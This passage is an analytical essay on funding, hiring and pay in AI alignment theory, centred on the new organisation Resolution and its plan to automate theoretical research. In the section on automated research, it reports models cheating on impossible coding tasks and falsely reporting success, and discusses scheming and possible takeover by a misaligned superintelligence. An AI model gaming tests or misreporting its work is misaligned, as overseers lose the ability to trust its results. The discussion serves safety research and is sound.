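ARIA soon funded much more practical work. In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced awards that included a project to make groups of learning AI systems safe enough for electricity grids. Grids are a sensible place to try Dalrymple's approach, because engineers already have good models of them and know what counts as failure. A complete solution based on this approach might need a comparable model of everything people value, which nobody has.

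ARIA supports alignment theory more broadly. It paid for a round of fellowships at Dovetail and backed the Alignment Project. It partly funded Ron Rothblum, who worked on the rewinding method, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking AI systems. Adding up the researchers each British funder supports would therefore count some of them twice.

### Wentworth's argument after FTX

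In mid-2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that good proposals were going unfunded. For several years, grantmakers had told him that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left. He wrote that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that a Lightspeed Grants round attracted far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported his own research, was short of money.

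Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on conversations, but someone from the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that the fund could use more money. He thought donors who had held back should now give, and it made less sense to pay for recruiting and training beginners. He did not know whether the shortage would last.

A commenter attributed the excess of applications to the collapse of FTX in November 2022. FTX had given money away freely and set a low standard for grants, which led to new projects and brought more people into the field. After the collapse, some promised grants never arrived, and some recipients were afraid to spend money they might have to return. Other funders then received more applications than they could handle in their next grant rounds. Biology had a similar problem after the boom in NIH funding.

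On this account, money had drawn people into alignment within a year or two, which counts against the view that extra funding achieves nothing, but isn't evidence of how good those people were. The commenter thought that FTX had probably funded some projects that nobody should have funded, as well as some very good ones from people without the right connections. Wentworth also didn't separate theory from the rest of alignment. Demski, who was looking for funding in 2024, is a clearer example of an unpaid theorist, but he is only one person.

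Another participant preferred no money to public money. This person expected that if a government spent $100 billion a year, there would be a flood of projects that were about alignment only in name. The people running them would soon outnumber everyone else and decide which work deserved praise and grants. Cancer research can survive a lot of waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no such test. The reply was that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, a fairly small field, and was nowhere near the point where more money would do harm.

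The Alignment Project is partly publicly funded, but its £27 million is a tiny fraction of $100 billion. Its theorists also publish proofs, which other people can check. A correct proof can still have little to do with alignment, so the worry about who judges relevance also applies to small calls.

### The 2025 call for technical safety research

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has changed its mind about what limits the field. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that when it began funding AI safety in 2015, there were few researchers and nobody was sure what they should do. It therefore paid mainly for training and new research centres and let them try different approaches. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that later became MATS.

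By early 2025 its staff thought that better AI models had made safety experiments more productive. They now saw a lack of funding and talent, rather than a lack of useful research approaches, as the main limit on technical safety work. They published a detailed call for proposals and changed the approval process to make grants faster. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made over 200 technical AI safety grants worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before. Berger credited the call with part of the increase.

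Technical safety research as a whole could evidently absorb another $111 million in a year. Berger did not give the share that went to theory, and the reason for the call was that experiments had become easier. Experiments can use up money on computing and engineers, while theorists need little besides salaries. Coefficient Giving does fund some alignment theory, including Aaronson's work at Texas through a three-year grant. Even 5 per cent of the 2025 total, or $7.9 million, would pay for about 20 theorists for a year at $400,000 each.

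By March 2026 money was becoming easier to find. Coefficient Giving had larger budgets for nearly all its funds, its biggest donor wanted to give faster, and Berger expected the AI boom to create new philanthropists. He still thought funding was well short of the opportunities, but he was writing about all the causes Coefficient Giving funds, including farm animals and global health. He also warned that its AI grants might not grow much in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use large sums later.

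In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A theorist who narrowly missed an award in February could not simply improve the proposal and try again. The Tübingen group's two years of funding will run out in about 2028, and newcomers with grants of that length may return to their old subjects if they find no further funding.

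### Grantmakers' time

A shortage of grantmakers can slow funding even when money is plentiful. One commenter on Wentworth's post reported asking Open Philanthropy staff about this at a conference and being told that they had too few qualified people to distribute AI safety money fast enough. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants after FTX collapsed, as a funder would if money were short. Both could be true, since a funder may have too little money for all its causes and too few staff for one of them.

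Short-staffed funders tend to prefer large grants. By one commenter's figures for 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging $1.3 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose staff apparently worked part-time, made 135 averaging $38,000. If each grant took about as long to assess, Open Philanthropy moved more than 30 times as much money per hour of work. The $160 million grant to Resolution is about 120 times the size of Open Philanthropy's average grant that year. Assessing an independent theorist who needs one salary takes a lot of staff time for the amount of money involved, even if the research is excellent.

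Theoretical research takes longer to review. Daniel Dewey spent more than 100 hours on MIRI's research and remained unconvinced. At 100 hours each, the 101 proposals on AISI's shortlist would have taken one person about six years of full-time work. AISI divided the reviews among experts, but few people can review alignment theory.

Funders also compete with other employers for people who can do this work. Coefficient Giving was recruiting people who could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and three of its longest-serving specialists in AI strategy left in 2025. Alex Holness-Tofts, who had run the Alignment Project's operations, left AISI and co-founded Resolution, according to MATS. Higher pay can help, but people who can recognise a promising new theory may prefer to do the research themselves. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across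 all its causes.

The formula for hiring works for grants too, with a limit on assessment in place of supervision:

new grants = min(budget ÷ average grant, good proposals, good proposals that staff have time to identify)

Suppose a funder has $20 million, makes grants averaging $500,000, and receives a large number of proposals, 60 of them good. Each of its two assessors can find and check 15 good ones in a year. The funder therefore makes 30 grants, leaving $5 million unspent and 30 good proposals unfunded. A third assessor would let it spend the whole budget on 40 grants. Without one, adding $5 million to the budget would fund no more research, and an outsider who saw the unspent money might conclude that the field had run out of talent.

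## Resolution: a $160 million grant for theorists and AI research labour

In June 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit, announced Sequent, a new organisation they later renamed Resolution. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, slightly more than the $157 million the funder had spent on all technical AI safety research in 2025. If talent limits alignment theory as tightly as people say, Resolution should find this money very hard to spend well.

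Resolution named seven founders when it launched. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously held the same job at AISI and before that worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts also came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. The other four came from Timaeus. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a neural network's structure forms as it trains.

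Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want good reasons to expect it to behave well in situations that nobody can test safely. Ideally they would have a proof, but they expect to fall well short of one. One of their aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. This is close to a complete-solution agenda, but only part of the grant will go to theory because Resolution will also pay for experiments and engineering.

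Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, welcomed the launch in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He thought groups like this one improved the chances of having better alignment methods before AI systems start to build their successors, and were independent enough to raise the alarm about AI companies.

### A grant that depends on hiring

Resolution receives $108 million as a base. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. The founders had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, so a single donor more than met their goal. Money was clearly not the limit for well-known researchers with a large plan in 2026, although two years earlier Abram Demski could not quickly find funding for one salary.

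The condition makes Resolution's ability to use the money part of the agreement. Suppose each member of staff costs $450,000 a year, including benefits and an office, and Resolution spends nothing on computing. The base would then pay 60 people for four years. With only 20 people it would last 12 years, and Coefficient Giving could use the remaining $52 million elsewhere. MIRI's donors had no such protection, and MIRI kept its reserves when it gave up on its agent foundations team.

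But a hiring target also gives an organisation a reason to lower its standards. Headcount is easier to verify than the quality of theorists, and Resolution's announcement doesn't explain how Coefficient Giving will define success. Computing needs are an even looser test, because a research group can always find more work for AI models. If heavy use of computing can make up for slow hiring, Resolution could receive the full $160 million without hiring many theorists.

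The base also includes a small budget for shared community infrastructure and grants to other alignment researchers. Resolution's staff are unusually well qualified to judge theoretical proposals, which few grantmakers can do, but reviewing them takes time away from the research they joined to do.

### Where the first people came from

Resolution planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. It now seems to be aiming for faster growth. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* listing describes an organisation "scaling to 60+ staff in six months", though the board used AI to write that summary.

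The organisation has publicly named 12 people in its launch post and in Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

| Background | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Irving, Pfau, Holness-Tofts | 3 |
| Timaeus | Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi | 4 |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat | 3 |
| Other alignment research | Jeremy Gillen, Kaarel Hänni | 2 |

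All 12 were already working on alignment. The headcount is higher because other researchers joined from AISI and Timaeus, but they also came from within the field. Announcements tend to name well-known people, so Resolution may have hired newcomers without publicising it. But on the public evidence, the grant has so far moved alignment researchers between organisations rather than increased their number.

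Moving them can still be worthwhile. The former MIRI researchers, who had no shared organisation after 2024, now have salaries, colleagues and a legal entity to work under. The founders also expect researchers in different areas to solve problems for one another. Research like ARC's, for example, keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, and a specialist in the same office might settle one. If superintelligence is two years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only four times before it arrives.

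The places these people left are worse off without them. AISI lost its chief scientist and others who had run the Alignment Project, which can't have made it easier to hold the second round that ministers had promised.

Growing to 60 people will require a different source of recruits. If half are theorists, Resolution needs 30. The five theory agendas for which Arb Research estimated headcount had 11 to 43 people in total in late 2025, so Resolution would have to hire most of the field or look outside it. It would also have to grow far faster than earlier groups. Starting from 15 people, it would need to add 12 to 32 a year to reach its original target in two years. MIRI's research team added four a year at its fastest, mostly engineers, and ARC gained fewer than one theorist a year.

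Irving wants to recruit outsiders. He told Tom Reed in an interview for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026 that he was looking for very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He thinks the world has never really put its best researchers on alignment, and that the definitions alignment needs may be fairly shallow. If so, a creative theorist new to the field might make progress in six months or a year. If alignment instead needs decades of deep theory, as some of MIRI's former researchers believe, hiring 30 newcomers won't produce that theory in time.

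Resolution's learning theory team had more applicants than it could assess by the summer. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* gave preference to people who applied by 28 September and welcomed those moving from other subjects. Applicants had to submit a cover letter, then sit an interview and a paid timed test, and they might also have a final conversation with senior researchers. Gillen's team planned to recruit more experienced people soon. Holness-Tofts may help with recruitment, and MIRI never had a full-time recruiter with a record like his. He previously built an automated headhunting product for 80,000 Hours that had led to more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance, according to MATS.

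### Directors with their own teams

A group of 60 would normally need a lot of supervision. Resolution plans to divide the work among a handful of research directors, who will report to Irving. Each director will choose what to research, hire their own staff and set their team's culture. The first areas include learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, the "personas" that language models adopt, and scalable oversight, which is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided.

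If each director can guide eight people, 40 to 80 staff would need five to ten directors. Irving would then manage at most ten people, and he could judge the directors without following every project. The founders compare this structure to universities that give successful professors larger laboratories. The structure depends on a skill they call meta-research taste, the ability to recognise other people's research taste.

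This structure reduces the supervision Irving has to do but makes each choice of director more important. At $450,000 a person, a director with eight staff controls about $4 million a year. A poor director could spend at that rate for a long time before anyone outside the team was sure they were doing a poor job. Resolution also says its choice of research areas will depend on which directors join. That is sensible if good directors are rarer than good topics. MIRI had done something similar when it began research that suited programmers.

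The structure may also avoid one of MIRI's worst problems. MIRI wanted recruits who shared its outlook, and its agent foundations team ended when the leadership lost hope in the work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would want to believe in a new research area "to some extent, but not that much". It hopes a few of its bets will succeed and doesn't expect to need them all. Gillen wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed everything else at Resolution, and that he generally gave higher priority to work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence than to technical safety research. MIRI's leaders hold much the same view, but at Resolution the team can continue its research.

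The programme can continue as long as the money lasts. Coefficient Giving is the only funder at first, so if it changed its mind, every team would be at risk at once.

### Pay

Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities offer, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board also listed a research scientist's job at the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, so Resolution's advertised pay bands can be compared with the pay for that job.

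| Employer and role | Yearly cash pay |
|---|---|
| Resolution, can complete a well-defined project (levels 3–4) | $236,000–346,000 |
| Resolution, can lead a larger and vaguer area (level 5) | $451,000 |
| Resolution, exceptional candidates (levels 6–7) | $670,000–930,000 |
| ARC, most full-time staff, 2023 | $150,000–400,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, research scientist | $170,000–220,000 |
| Anthropic, temporary residency for senior quantitative people, 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |

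Resolution can compete with Anthropic's residency on cash, but not on shares. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic's stock rose 17 per cent on its first day of trading in November. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the offer price gained $170,000 that day.

These bands apply to people who work in Berkeley. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing, an engineer at level 4 earns $346,000 there but $208,000 working remotely, and Resolution considers remote work only in exceptional cases. This fits the founders' wish to have people in one building. But a theorist with a family or a university post abroad would have to move to earn the higher rate, so Resolution can attract fewer people than the headline salaries suggest.

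Other alignment groups may have to raise their pay as well. A senior theorist at the top of ARC's 2023 range would earn $51,000 more at Resolution's level 5. If ARC gives everyone a matching raise, its payroll will rise even if it hires no new theorists, as happened to companies that competed with government-funded laboratories in the 1980s. Resolution would then have made theory more expensive for donors to other groups.

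Funders can compete with AI companies on the kind of work they offer as well as on pay. Irving said the companies do hardly any theory, because experiments have worked so well in machine learning for decades that their staff have little reason to try anything else. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* advertises work on risks that the team can quantify. A theorist who wants to study something nobody can yet measure may therefore prefer Resolution, even at a lower income. However, Tsimerman's first choice was OpenAI.

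Irving also argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave, mainly for governments and nonprofits, because they have so many colleagues that one more or fewer makes little difference. If he is right, Resolution adds more to the field when it hires from a company than when it hires from ARC. Company researchers also already know how large models are trained. Resolution needs the same companies' most advanced models for its research, but it expects that some will go long periods without being widely available and that companies may demand strong security before sharing them.

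### Experienced researchers only

The founders admit that a shortage of experienced researchers makes it hard for donors to start new organisations, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting those researchers itself. Resolution doesn't plan to hire or develop anyone who still needs a lot of mentoring. The founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers, which they call unwelcome.

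The policy makes sense for Resolution alone, because a trainee takes up a director's time now and may not be useful before superintelligence arrives, which Irving thinks will most likely happen within two or three years. But it could leave the field with fewer new researchers and supervisors. Suppose ten senior researchers each guide three people over three years, and one in five of those trainees becomes able to guide others. If four of the ten join an organisation where they train nobody, the field gets 18 trainees instead of 30, and between three and four new supervisors instead of six.

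The policy is already less strict than it sounds. Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later, Demski is mentoring MATS fellows, and MATS lists Holness-Tofts as a mentor for people who want to found organisations. Resolution also hopes to publish quickly and share its research software with other groups. All of this helps, but AI tools and published papers are poor replacements for an hour a week with someone who knows which problems matter.

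Irving had seen the same shortage in government, where he said AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. AISI's alignment team had responded by trying to bring more people into the field. At Resolution he is relying more on AI to do research.

### How AI systems would do theory

The plan rests on an argument that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check their success, and a proof is either correct or not. A theorist would choose definitions and decide how to model a situation, while AI systems working under the theorist would generate conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests.

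Research on debate between AI systems illustrates how the stages might fit together. While at OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes to run debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could build a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. When the honest debater objected that something must be wrong, the other could ask where. Theorists later described the problem mathematically but still have no good solution.

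Suppose a theorist now proposes a condition under which the honest side should always win. An AI system could search for a proof or a counterexample within days. If it finds a proof, other systems could train small models to debate under that condition and check whether they behave as the theorem predicts. The theorist would then have to judge whether the condition is relevant to superintelligent systems. If it isn't, the theorist needs a better definition and the process starts again.

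The founders combine theory with experiments because each can catch errors the other misses. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. If a theoretical test keeps all ten and wrongly passes a tenth of the rest, 109 remain. If experiments then filter those equally well, about 20 remain, half of them good, which is few enough for a person to read. But this works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If a theorem and an experiment rely on the same mistaken assumption about how a model learns, the second test may remove almost none of the remaining bad ideas.

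Resolution expected to begin with more ordinary work: building coding tools, writing prompts, and setting up one company's model to check the work of another's. People and machines would gradually build up a large body of results. The founders did not expect to leave models running alone on a long list of problems, as others had done with open problems in mathematics.

### Strong at proofs, weaker at judgement

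The mathematical half of the plan looks better now than it did in June, when the founders' main example was an AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, and OpenAI had a computer-checked version in Lean the next day, as it reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Confirming that a result like that is correct takes hardly any human time.

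Standard test results support this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

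All of these problems were clearly stated, unlike most problems in theoretical alignment research. Resolution's founders wrote that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that models were certainly worse than the best human researchers at working out what to prove or test.

Epoch AI has since measured something closer to this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to people. The two best models scored 65 per cent. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.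 They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The last weakness is a particular problem for Resolution. If AI systems filter the output of other AI systems, they may pass work that a good researcher would reject, and checking with another company's model will help only if that model has different preferences.

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, so its tasks are only a rough substitute for alignment theory. Scores are also rising fast. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in November, 17 points above October's best score. It would be unwise to plan on models staying bad at research judgement. Irving expects them to lag on such tasks by less than a few years, and he told 80,000 Hours he was sad that nobody published a good curve of their progress.

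Some alignment research already suits AI systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested them on ten failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, and compared them with 28 people who had published on the relevant failure. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A complete-solution agenda consists largely of such research.

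### Errors that reviewers miss

The most detailed objection to relying on AI systems as researchers came from inside the project. A month before the launch, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argued that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that a new system is safe, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Irving and Pfau were two of the paper's four co-authors.

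Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding how much a theorem reveals about a future AI system is one such task, and deciding which research directions deserve more money is another, but proving a stated theorem is not. People make mistakes on such tasks too, as physicists did over the ether until experiments and a better theory corrected them. In alignment, the correction might come only after someone had deployed a dangerous system.

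Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes will be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss. Models also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers with many papers to review will also read each one less carefully.

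Models from spring 2026 gave some grounds for this worry. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of cases. But according to the paper, most such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Ten sound papers can mislead a reviewer who treats them as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking that a new system is equally likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) or not. Each paper reports a result that is three times as likely if the system is not scheming. If the results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000 (3¹⁰ = 59,049). If all ten rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single result, it falls only to 1 in 4. AI systems that do research and have the same training are more likely than human researchers to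 share assumptions without anyone noticing.

Irving added that developers can recover from mistakes in making AI more capable, because a weak model disappoints its users and someone fixes it. But a mistake in aligning a superintelligent system might let it take over before anyone can try again.

Christiano similarly fears that AI systems' conceptual research will look good in the short term but remain poor, making people even more of a bottleneck just when events are moving fastest. He wants people to do some of the thinking in advance, whereas Irving treats the problem mainly as a reason to prepare for automation. However, ARC is also hiring someone to lead the automation of its research.

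Resolution accepts much of this criticism. Its founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, and they plan to study how it could fail while trying to make it succeed. They propose to use theory as an extra check and human research taste as a guide, and to run a range of projects in one place so that a team that discovers a problem can warn the others. They also hope to record how experts make decisions and use the data to improve the models' judgement. The philosophy team will examine which kinds of conceptual work researchers should delegate to AI at all.

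This is a reasonable reply to the risk of false proofs, but a weaker one to the risk of valid proofs about the wrong thing. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that "honest" in the theorem means what people want from an AI system. Gillen, whose team works on some of the vaguest concepts in the field, joined partly to try AI assistance and wrote that he didn't know how much it would help.

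Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a model the early notes from projects that ended after its training data did, and seeing whether it continues them as well as the people who did the work. A donor could pay for such a test in alignment theory before paying for large amounts of AI labour. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having AI systems replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones that capture its lessons. The measure of success would be how well another system could predict the original conclusions from the new papers. This could save reviewers a lot of reading, if the new papers preserve what matters.

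### When proofs are cheap

A simple calculation shows which limit would then matter most. The figures here and in the table are invented. Suppose Resolution has 20 theorists who each spend 1,500 hours a year on research, 30,000 hours in total. Without AI, a useful result takes 40 hours to formulate, 240 to prove and test, and 20 to check and interpret.

| What AI systems do | Human hours per useful result | Useful results a year |
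|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 100 |
| All proofs and experiments | 60 | 500 |
| The same, but each result takes 60 hours to check | 100 | 300 |
| They also choose the questions, and 1 result in 10 is useful | 600 | 50 |
| The same, but people reject each useless result in 2 hours | 78 | 385 |

If proofs take no human time, the group becomes five times as productive. More computing adds nothing beyond that, because people still have to formulate problems and check results. If AI-written work takes longer to check, much of the gain disappears. If AI systems also choose the questions, with little research taste, the group gets fewer useful results than it did without AI, unless its theorists can quickly recognise a useless result.

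In the hiring formula, AI systems remove the shortage of candidates, which leaves supervision capacity as the smallest number. Resolution can run as many AI researchers as it can pay for, but the same 20 people must judge all their work. Irving expects strongly diminishing returns from spending on AI models within a single research area.

Cheap proofs also make a good theorist more valuable. In the first row, one more theorist adds five useful results a year, so each result costs about $90,000 at Resolution's level 5 salary. In the second row, the same theorist adds 25, at about $18,000 each. AI labour would therefore make alignment theory more talent-limited until models can both prove and judge results. This is the best argument for Resolution's high salaries and for training more people who could judge results.

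If models acquire that judgement soon, the remaining limit is money for computing. But they would probably acquire it shortly before superintelligence, which would leave little time to use it.

### The next donations

Resolution expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich through Anthropic's share sale. Its founders were already preparing to raise at least ten times their original goal, or $1 billion to $1.5 billion, if they could show that many AI-assisted projects were succeeding in parallel.

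The sums are plausible. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, by the Associated Press's figures, so a shareholder who gave away one ten-thousandth of the company would donate $175 million, more than the Resolution grant. Staff often can't sell their shares until some months after a listing, and nobody knows how much they will give or how much of it will go to theory.

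Such donors will need advice on which theorists to support, and few people can give it. One who can, Christiano, is on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he also runs ARC, which would be an obvious candidate for the foundation's money.
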